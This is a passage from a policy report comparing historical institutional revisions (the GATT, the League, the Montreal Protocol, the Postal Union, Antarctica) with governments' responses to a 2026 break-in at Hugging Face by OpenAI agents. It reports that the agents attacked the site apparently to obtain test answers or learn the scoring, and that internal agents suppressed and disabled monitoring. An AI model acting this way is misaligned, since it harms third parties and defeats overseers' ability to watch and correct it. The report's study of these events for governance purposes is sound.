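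One reader argued that the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to let the same investigators in next time. The reader wanted AI companies to give investigators the access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Greenblatt and the other investigators, who took no payment from OpenAI, thought its cooperation set an excellent precedent. Both assessments can be right, because the public learned far more from the report than it would have from OpenAI's account alone, but another company could refuse to cooperate even this much.

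### Five months of responses

The table counts days from 13 July, the end of the period that METR and Redwood studied.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the break-in | 8 |
| 23 July | Members of the House introduce the FRONTIER Act | 10 |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | 15 |
| 26 August | OpenAI, and METR with Redwood, publish their reports | 44 |
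| Late September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord with the White House | About 79 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 126 |
| 30 November | Anthropic's chief executive outlines a federal law | 140 |
| By 4 December | Members of Congress have put forward two stronger bills | 144 |

OpenAI could act first because it needed nobody's permission. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training its models. OpenAI also promised better-isolated tests, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. But in early October it reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the lawsuit described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

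*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord covers internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the government announced that the six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) would each hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

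California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is using existing state laws against OpenAI. He accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a community shares. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay penalties. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. If Bonta wins, the order will bind OpenAI but no other company.

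*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that congressional committees had approved 11 AI bills by 17 September and that none had reached the House floor. As of 4 December there were three serious bills on advanced AI, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares for the newsletter *Transformer*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

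| Bill | Who tests the models? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow if the regulator requires them |

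Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the pace of development. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against others, which would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

So 144 days after this failure, there was still no binding federal rule. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act and the president signed it in January 2027, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. Most of the other measures would start 18 months later, in July 2028, two years after the break-in. That would be quicker than almost any treaty revision, but Hashim still calls it "a very, very long wait" given how fast AI is advancing.

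### Should governments prepare for a crisis or wait for one?

Chatham House, a British research institute, argued in March 2026 that serious governance of AI will probably come only after a crisis, and that people should therefore have designs for it ready. There is some historical support for the prediction. Governments agreed on stronger nuclear inspections only after finding Iraq's secret programme, and they replaced the League of Nations only after the Second World War.

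Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. They could act that quickly because they already had the text. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, explains that the bill grew out of a larger proposal, the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. That draft had come out seven weeks earlier, and the essay *Congress moves at tech pace* called the interval fast for Congress on any subject.

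Trahan later revised the bill, and by December Obernolte was still in talks about it but had not formally backed the new version. Preparing a text in advance had shortened the drafting, which was already the quick part of the process, but had done little to win votes.

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues against building institutions early. The EU AI Act shows one danger, since the first proposal left out general-purpose models. If an institution is designed around the wrong problem, its staff and the companies that have adapted to it may resist changing it. A design on paper is much easier to discard, so Leicht's view is compatible with Chatham House's advice to prepare plans.

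Relying on a crisis is risky because the first serious crisis might be one we can't recover from, which would make the plans useless. An attack by 700 agents on a power grid or a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses could have done far more harm than an attack on a website for sharing models.

People may also disagree about what caused a crisis. Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to get the answers to a test. METR and Redwood found that more of them wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The first explanation suggests guarding the answers better, while the second suggests that training taught the agents to care more about their score than the task. One LessWrong reader blamed the test itself and wanted OpenAI to stop using it, citing the report's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the test's target programs could not be broken into in the intended way. Bonta blames OpenAI's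 lack of oversight. Each explanation would lead to a different rule, and several may be partly right.

A mild incident can also reassure people who should be worried. Because the agents did so little harm, a government could reasonably conclude that the existing safeguards had nearly worked, or that companies could fix the problem themselves. Even the crises in Manchuria and Ethiopia did not lead members to strengthen the League. If governments will act only after a disaster, waiting for one risks a disaster too large to recover from.

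### Slowing AI down to give institutions time

"Pacing the Frontier" calls for governments to be able to slow AI development before such a disaster. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed the statement (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stressed that the statement asks for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

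A company that slows down alone may fall behind. Axios described this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. On 4 September, the state lawmakers behind three of the country's strongest AI safety laws asked the companies to agree immediately among themselves on a framework for pacing development. In their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they said such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

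Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* about how slowly governments move, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, proposes a federal law. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits.

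Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, sets out the five parts of the plan, which would apply only to companies at or near the front of the field:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a leading model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed testers would examine the models and could block both their release and further training.
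3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
4. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A wait would interrupt this cycle at each new model, because researchers would have to keep using the previous one for a while. Safety researchers could use the new model immediately, at least under the version that Anthropic has adopted, so their work might catch up somewhat.

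Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic is trying 14 days for now. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems.

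### How much could anyone do in 90 days?

METR and Redwood took 44 days to produce their report, which they published 36 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. A similar investigation would fit into a wait of 60 to 90 days, but not into one of 14 days. California filed its lawsuit 118 days after the disclosure, about a month after the longest wait would have ended. The proposed wait is therefore long enough for outsiders to find a serious fault in a model and for its developer to fix it, if both work quickly, but too short for Congress to pass a law.

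Several waits in a row would help more. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that after recursive self-improvement takes off, AI would need six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models to reach the level he fears. He considers this assumption optimistic. Anthropic's 14-day wait, repeated for each generation, could then add at most 84 days. Waits of 60 days could add as much as a year, and waits of 90 days as much as 540 days, roughly the 18 months that most of the SAFE AI Act would need to take effect.

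But the real delay would be shorter than these totals, because researchers could keep using the older model during each wait. The wait is meant to give Congress more time, but Congress would have to pass it into law before recursive self-improvement began, and Amodei thinks models could be capable of that in the near future.

The SAFE AI Act has the same problem. At the tenfold pace that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, the 18 months before most of its measures took effect would contain 15 years of technological change. Its emergency powers would start much sooner and would let the Commerce Secretary halt a model, but the Secretary would still need to know which model to stop. Until the government had its own evaluators inside the companies, it would rely largely on what the companies chose to reveal.

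Legal researchers Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock propose "radical optionality", in which governments would build up their ability to understand and respond to AI now, but postpone heavy rules until they had better reason to impose them. A government that had already hired evaluators and secured access to the companies might not need 18 months to put a law into effect. It could also have done its own examination of the Hugging Face break-in, without depending on OpenAI's terms. If the danger turned out to be smaller than feared, the government would have spent some money on expertise and could choose not to write the heavy rules.

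This approach addresses Leicht's worry about early institutions better than a full licensing system would, because evaluators can switch to a new problem more easily than legislators can amend a statute. But somebody still has to decide when to impose heavy rules. Governments could build all the capacity that Winter and Bullock want and then wait too long to use it, as the European Commission has with its power to update the computing threshold.

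### Too slow, too fast or too convenient for Anthropic?

Häggström thinks Amodei's offer is hopelessly small. He compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After the September essay he thought Amodei wanted to slow down to about 50, but after the November one he raised that estimate to 85. Häggström himself wants to stop the car. If the edge stands for an unrecoverable failure and nobody knows where it is, slowing down a little helps only if the driver uses the extra time to locate it.

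Other critics think the plan goes too far or suspect the motives behind it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative *National Review*, reported an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them, for example to keep out competitors.

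The charge has some force against the plan's testing and auditing rules. A new competitor developing frontier models would have to pay for tests and outside evaluators that Anthropic had already learned to work with. Anthropic would also be helping to decide what counted as a safe model. The charge is weaker against the waiting period, which would hurt the leading company most. While its best model was held back, its rivals could keep using their own older models to catch up. Smaller companies would be exempt from the whole plan. Whatever Anthropic's motives, Congress could reduce the risk of capture by having the government choose the testers and set the thresholds, as the SAFE AI Act would do with its evaluators and standards.

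A more practical objection is that Chinese companies could catch up during the waits. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead if China did not slow down too. Amodei's answer is to tighten export controls on China while seeking a safety agreement with it. The controls might preserve the lead for a while, but they could make an agreement harder to reach. Without an agreement, the waits would probably have to stay short.

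The politics favour a weaker law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Londono sees this as a chance for rules that deal with the main dangers without holding back innovation. A modest law could still require companies to report incidents and let outsiders investigate them without the developer's permission.

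## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Governments corrected the rules in six of the seven cases, after two to 47 years. In the table, these years run from the adoption of the first version to the adoption of the corrected one. In the seventh case, the Hugging Face break-in, Congress has not yet passed a law.

| Case | First version | What went wrong | Years to the corrected version | What forced the change | Could the parties recover? | Was revision planned? |
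|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade disputes | GATT, 1948 | The losing country could block a ruling | 47 | A wider trade deal that countries could not afford to refuse | Yes | Not of this kind |
| Collective security | League of Nations, 1920 | Members would not stop large aggressors | Almost 26 | The Second World War | Most could, but tens of millions of people died | Amendments were possible, with no set date |
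| Ozone | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | The cuts were too small | 3.5 | Measurements from Antarctica | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear inspections | Standard agreement, 1971 | Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme | 26 | Proof of the programme, after a war | Yes, partly through luck | The NPT had a vote after 25 years, but not on inspections |
| Satellites | Intelsat's interim agreement, 1964 | One country held most of the votes | 8.5 | A duty to renegotiate, and America's need for partners | Yes | Yes |
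| AI in the EU | AI Act, 2024 | Standards and authorities were not ready | 2 | An approaching deadline | Yes | Yes, though by other routes |
| AI agents in the US | Companies' own safeguards, up to July 2026 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No federal law after 144 days | The break-in, so far without success | Yes | No |

### What made revision fast or slow

The three revisions that governments had planned for took 2 to 8.5 years, while the other three took about 26 years or longer. Planning may not be why the first three were faster, because governments may write revision into an agreement when they already expect it to be easy. Planned revisions also sometimes come too late. The Kyoto Protocol had an amendment procedure, but its new targets became binding on the day they expired.

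The delays came at different stages. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay over nuclear inspections, but governments already knew what was wrong with the League and with the GATT's veto.

Four of the six completed revisions happened without a disaster, so governments do not always need one. But the two exceptions both concerned security, where a country that makes concessions may put itself in danger. Military AI resembles those two cases more than the ones about refrigerants or satellites.

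Reform also depended on whether the states that had to give up power needed the other members. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat because it still needed the other members, while the permanent members of the UN Security Council have never needed the others enough to give up their veto.

### Do lasting institutions need a failed predecessor?

The first premise of the argument about AI is that good international institutions usually come from revising ones that failed. The WTO and the United Nations make this seem plausible, but they are only two famous examples among many institutions.

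Between 1815 and 2005, governments founded 561 intergovernmental organizations with at least three member states, a permanent secretariat, regular meetings and a budget. By 2015, 218 of them (39 percent) no longer existed. They had lasted 23 years on average, and about half had ended within twenty years. Only four ended because their founding treaties expired.

Successors replaced 61 of the dead organizations. Even if each had a different successor, the successors would make up only about a ninth of all the organizations founded. This suggests that most organizations did not begin as the replacement for a failed one. The test is rough, because it leaves out attempts that never became working organizations, such as the International Trade Organization, and counts short-lived organizations as well as lasting ones.

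National constitutions provide a larger sample of second attempts. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identified 792 constitutional systems in independent states since 1789. By 2006, countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force. The average lifespan was 17 years, and only 19 percent were expected to last 50 years.

The average lifespan of a constitution was 21 years up to the First World War and has been 12 since, though it should have risen if drafters had learned steadily from failed constitutions. After allowing for coups, lost wars and other dangers, Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions adopted since 1945 faced a risk of replacement about 70 percent higher than those adopted before 1919. Replacing a constitution does little good if the people in power don't want to obey it. The Dominican Republic has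 written 29 constitutions since 1844, the most of any country, and had authoritarian governments for most of that time.

How long a constitution lasts is an imperfect measure of learning from past failures, since coups can end good constitutions and bad ones sometimes survive. Still, the evidence counts against the idea that repeated failure reliably produces something better.

Flexibility seems to help more. Elkins and colleagues estimated how each country's amendment procedure affected the chance of an amendment, then compared how long the constitutions lasted. A constitution that was fairly easy to amend had a 70 percent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 percent for one that was fairly hard to amend.

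Part of this gap may come from the definitions. Elkins and colleagues counted a change as an amendment if the country followed the existing procedure, and as a replacement if it did not. A country could rewrite almost everything through amendments and still have the "same" constitution, as South Korea has done. But such cases seem unusual. Across 92 features of the texts, constitutions after a year of amendments correlated at 0.98 with the earlier version, compared with 0.53 for replacements and their predecessors.

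Norway's constitution fits the general finding. In a paper for its bicentenary, Ginsburg and Melton credited its survival mainly to how easy it is to change, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). The United States is a counterexample, because its constitution is older and very hard to amend, though its courts have made up for some of that rigidity by reinterpreting the text.

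So the premise needs changing. Lasting institutions usually need some way to adapt, but they do not usually need a failed predecessor.

### The failures that are missing from the record

Survivorship bias is the mistake of drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted while overlooking those that disappeared. Someone who studies only today's institutions will find several that grew out of earlier failures but will miss the failures that led to nothing, and so may conclude that failure is a useful stage of development.

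Those missing cases are especially important for security. When a technical organization ended, another often replaced it because countries still wanted the service. Security organizations were more likely to disappear during wars and other upheavals without being replaced. The League of Nations is famous partly because it did have a successor, the United Nations.

Studying only famous organizations also makes institutions look more durable than they are. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies 21 major organizations that have died since 1815, but finds that major ones die much less often than minor ones. People who design AI institutions will study the major ones, but a new institution may start out small and easy to abandon.

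The seven cases in the table have the same bias, because each could be included only if people were still able to correct the rules afterward, or at least to try. If the Cuban missile crisis had become a nuclear war, there might be no historians to add it to the table. The absence of a global unrecoverable failure is therefore weak evidence that the risk was small.

The record is more informative for smaller disasters, such as the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states, because other people survived to write about them.

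### How the Universal Postal Union succeeded early

The Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail, has lasted since 1874. It did not replace a failed organization, though an earlier negotiation had failed. By the 19th century, countries exchanged mail under a complicated set of agreements between pairs of governments. Delegates from 15 countries met in Paris in 1863 and agreed on general principles but not on a treaty, according to the Universal Postal Union.

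Heinrich von Stephan, a German postal official, revived the idea in 1868. According to Linn's Stamp News, he proposed treating all member countries as a single postal territory with uniform rates. Twenty-one countries agreed to a treaty in Bern six years later.

The founders made the treaty easy to join and easy to correct. The text in "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty Concerning the Formation of a General Postal Union* has several features that recent designers of adaptive rules would recognize:

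- The first term lasted three years. After that, the treaty continued indefinitely, but any country could leave on a year's notice.
- Members would meet at least every three years to improve the system, with one vote each.
- Postal administrations could change the detailed regulations by common consent, without rewriting the treaty.
- The standard letter rate was 25 centimes, but countries could temporarily charge anything from 20 to 32.
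- Countries kept their own domestic postal laws.

The Postal Union's members replaced its treaty with a new convention in 1878, less than three years after the treaty took effect. The union therefore also went through trial and error, but quickly and without a collapse.

The Universal Postal Union's problem was unusually well suited to trial and error. Every country gained from being able to send letters abroad, and a badly chosen postal rate did little damage before the next meeting could correct it. The historian Richard John, in a chapter of *International Organizations and the Media in the Nineteenth and Twentieth Centuries* (Brendebach, Herzer and Tworek 2018), writes that the Union's administrators set standards for the form of the mail and stayed out of disputes about its content. They also kept a low profile, which helped them avoid the rivalries of the great powers.

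Even so, one fault lasted for most of a century. Under the 1874 treaty, each country kept the postage it collected, so countries didn't need to keep accounts with each other. But those that received much more mail than they sent had to deliver the excess without payment. In 1969 members introduced a charge for delivery, called terminal dues. According to Pacific Standard's *The International Postal System Is Profoundly Broken*, a uniform charge then overpaid countries with low delivery costs. Technical cooperation became much harder once some countries clearly gained from it and others clearly lost.

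### Why governments could agree on Antarctica

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, during the Cold War. They banned military activity and nuclear explosions on the continent and opened every station to inspection. No earlier Antarctic organization had failed, but seven countries claimed parts of the territory, and three of the claims overlapped.

The negotiators froze these claims instead of settling them, so nothing a country did while the treaty was in force would strengthen or weaken its case, as Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Antarctic Treaty* explains. They also left out mining. Nobody urgently needed rules for it in 1959, and the negotiators knew a broader agreement would be harder to reach, according to *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention*.

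The parties to the Antarctic Treaty had little to give up. The historian Peter Beck argues in *Fifty years on* that the great powers mainly wanted to deny Antarctica to each other, rather than use it for their own forces. He quotes John Heap, a British official, who thought governments gained little from the treaty but feared what they might lose without it. Antarctica also had no local population to consult and no profitable industry to restrain.

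Scientists had also tested cooperation before the Antarctic Treaty. During the International Geophysical Year, an 18-month research programme that began in July 1957, a dozen countries set up about 50 stations in Antarctica. Governments saw that American and Soviet scientists could work together there, so the treaty extended an arrangement that already functioned.

Timing helped as well. Beck points out that the signing came about five months before the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which badly damaged relations between the two countries. If the negotiators had waited for a more complete treaty, they might have missed their chance.

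The treaty has no end date, although many people, including two diplomats who had worked on it, believed it would expire in 1991. Members could ask for a review conference after 30 years, but they had less need of one because they already met regularly to add new measures. In 1981 they decided to negotiate rules for mining before anyone made a major discovery, partly because agreement would be harder once a country had something to lose. They abandoned the resulting convention before it took effect and could do any harm, then made a second attempt in 1991, when they agreed on stricter environmental protection.

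Some AI problems resemble these two. A common format for reporting accidents would be a technical standard that could benefit most countries. Before any government depends on AI to control its nuclear weapons, governments could also agree not to use it that way. Limiting the most capable models is harder because companies and armed forces already expect to gain from them.

### A model of repeated attempts

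A simple model can separate the value of having more attempts from the value of making failure survivable. The model is original to this report, and its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose each attempt to build an institution succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure is unrecoverable with probability *q*. There is time for at most *n* attempts, and the parties stop once one succeeds.

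The parties get another attempt only if the current one fails and they can recover. The chance of this is:

*r = (1 − p)(1 − q)*

The chance of succeeding on the first attempt is *p*. The chance of reaching the second and succeeding there is *rp*, for the third it is *r²p*, and so on. Adding these up gives the total chance of success:

*p(1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)*

If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of working, the results are as follows.

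| Chance that a failure is unrecoverable | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 51% | 83% | 97% | 100% |
| 10% | 30% | 49% | 73% | 80% | 81% |
| 50% | 30% | 41% | 46% | 46% | 46% |

If the parties can recover from every failure, time is the main constraint. With five attempts, there is a 17 percent chance that nothing works in time, but the parties can carry on afterwards. If half of all failures are unrecoverable, the parties rarely run out of time, because they have about a 54 percent chance of suffering an unrecoverable failure within five attempts.

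In that second situation, attempts after the fifth add less than a third of a percentage point to the chance of success. Reducing the chance that a failure is unrecoverable from 50 to 10 percent would raise the chance of success within five attempts from 46 to 73 percent. A better first design would also help. One attempt with a 50 percent chance of working is better than unlimited attempts at 30 percent each if half the failures are unrecoverable.

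The model leaves out learning. Suppose the parties learn enough from each recoverable failure to add ten percentage points to their next chance, so that *p* rises from 30 to 70 percent over five attempts. If all failures are recoverable, learning raises the total chance of success from 83 to about 97 percent. If half are unrecoverable, learning raises it only from 46 to 51 percent, because the parties often don't get to use what they learned.

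In the model, every attempt also either clearly succeeds or clearly fails. A real institution may work just well enough that no one replaces it, as has happened with the UN, helped by its Charter's amendment rules. A bad attempt can therefore become locked in without a catastrophe. In the model this would be an unrecoverable failure, but the people involved might think for years that they could still fix it.

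The danger may change over time too. If the first two attempts came while AI was weaker, and only 10 percent of failures at that stage were unrecoverable, the chance of success within five attempts would be 66 percent, even if that share then rose to 50 percent. This assumes that early attempts are as likely to work as later ones and that a solution found early would still work once AI is more powerful. Neither is certain, but the calculation gives a reason to make some mistakes early, while more of them are recoverable.

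### What could happen ten times faster?

If AI made every part of revision ten times faster, most of the historical intervals would fit into a short AI transition.

| Revision | Actual time | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the GATT veto | 47 years | 4.7 years |
| Replacing the League, or correcting nuclear inspections | About 26 years | 2.6 years |
| Replacing Intelsat's interim agreement | 8.5 years | 10 months |
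| Tightening the Montreal Protocol | 3.5 years | 4 months |
| Revising the EU AI Act | 2 years | 10 weeks |

But AI would not speed up every part of the process equally. It could draft texts, translate them, compare thousands of comments and search for loopholes in hours. It could also help inspectors find suspicious patterns in satellite images, trade records or electricity use. In nuclear inspections, finding the fault took 20 years and correcting it took six. Finding the fault ten times faster would have cut the total from 26 years to eight, while correcting it ten times faster would have saved about five years.

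Speeding up the 14 months of work on the UN Charter in the same way would have saved only about a year out of almost 26.

Some evidence takes time to gather, however fast the analysis is. The Antarctic ozone hole forms once a year, so faster computers would not have given scientists more ozone holes to measure. Factory trials and court cases may also take time that faster analysis cannot save. Some evidence for AI rules can be gathered faster because developers can run many tests on software in a day, although these tests may miss what happens when millions of people use it.

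The steps that are hardest to shorten are those in which people decide whether to trust each other or give up power. In the same collection as Beck's article, Paul Berkman counts sixty secret meetings on Antarctica over about eighteen months. At ten times that pace, the delegates would have met more than once a day for eight weeks. AI could prepare them better, but they would still need time to consult their governments and judge whether the other side meant what it said.

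Governments could let AI systems negotiate and approve changes without them. That would remove much of the delay, but ministers, legislatures and voters would lose the chance to notice that they disagreed. A safer way to save time is for people to agree in advance on who may change a rule and within what limits. The parties to the Montreal Protocol did this when they allowed adjustments to take effect without ratification, which saved time in the 1990s.

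### Flexible rules and reliable promises

Rules that are easy to change are also easier to weaken. In Koremenos's model, states renegotiate to correct an unfair result, but a government can also use renegotiation to get out of terms that were fair. A country may accept a limit on its AI programme only if it expects its rivals to comply for years, and it has less reason to trust their promise if they can rewrite the limit whenever it becomes inconvenient.

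Americans had a version of this argument soon after they adopted their constitution. Thomas Jefferson thought each generation should write its own and proposed that constitutions expire after 19 years. James Madison saw more value in constitutions that lasted (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton 2009, *Introduction*). Jefferson worried that people would have to live under rules they had never chosen. AI could make that worry more serious if it allowed one generation to enforce its choices indefinitely.

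Elkins and colleagues mostly side with Madison. They argue that citizens need time to learn what a constitution requires before they can defend it, and that frequent changes let ambitious leaders arrange the rules to suit themselves. They report that countries whose constitutions had lasted more than 17 years received about four times as much foreign investment as countries with younger ones. They do not claim that the constitutions caused this, since peaceful and prosperous countries may find it easier to keep both their constitutions and their foreign investment.

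Their own examples show the danger of measuring success by survival. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia used constitutional amendments to remove limits on their re-election. The constitutions survived because the leaders they were supposed to restrain could get those limits removed. An AI treaty could survive in the same way if its strongest member rewrote every limit that constrained it.

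Governments can reduce this conflict by making some parts of an agreement easier to change than others. Under the first postal treaty, officials could adjust detailed regulations while the main commitments stayed in place. Antarctic Treaty members kept the ban on military activity and added environmental rules. For AI, regulators might update tests and computing thresholds every few months, but they might need a much larger majority to lift a ban on systems that obey a single ruler.

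Whether a change tightens or loosens a rule also matters. Governments that tighten a rule on publishing a model's weights can relax it later if it proves unnecessary, but if they relax it first, they cannot recover the copies that people have already made. This is a reason to require a larger majority to loosen such a rule than to tighten it. But governments may refuse to join if they expect the limits only to get stricter. An end date might persuade them, but for the most dangerous systems, a single government could then end the protection by refusing to renew it.
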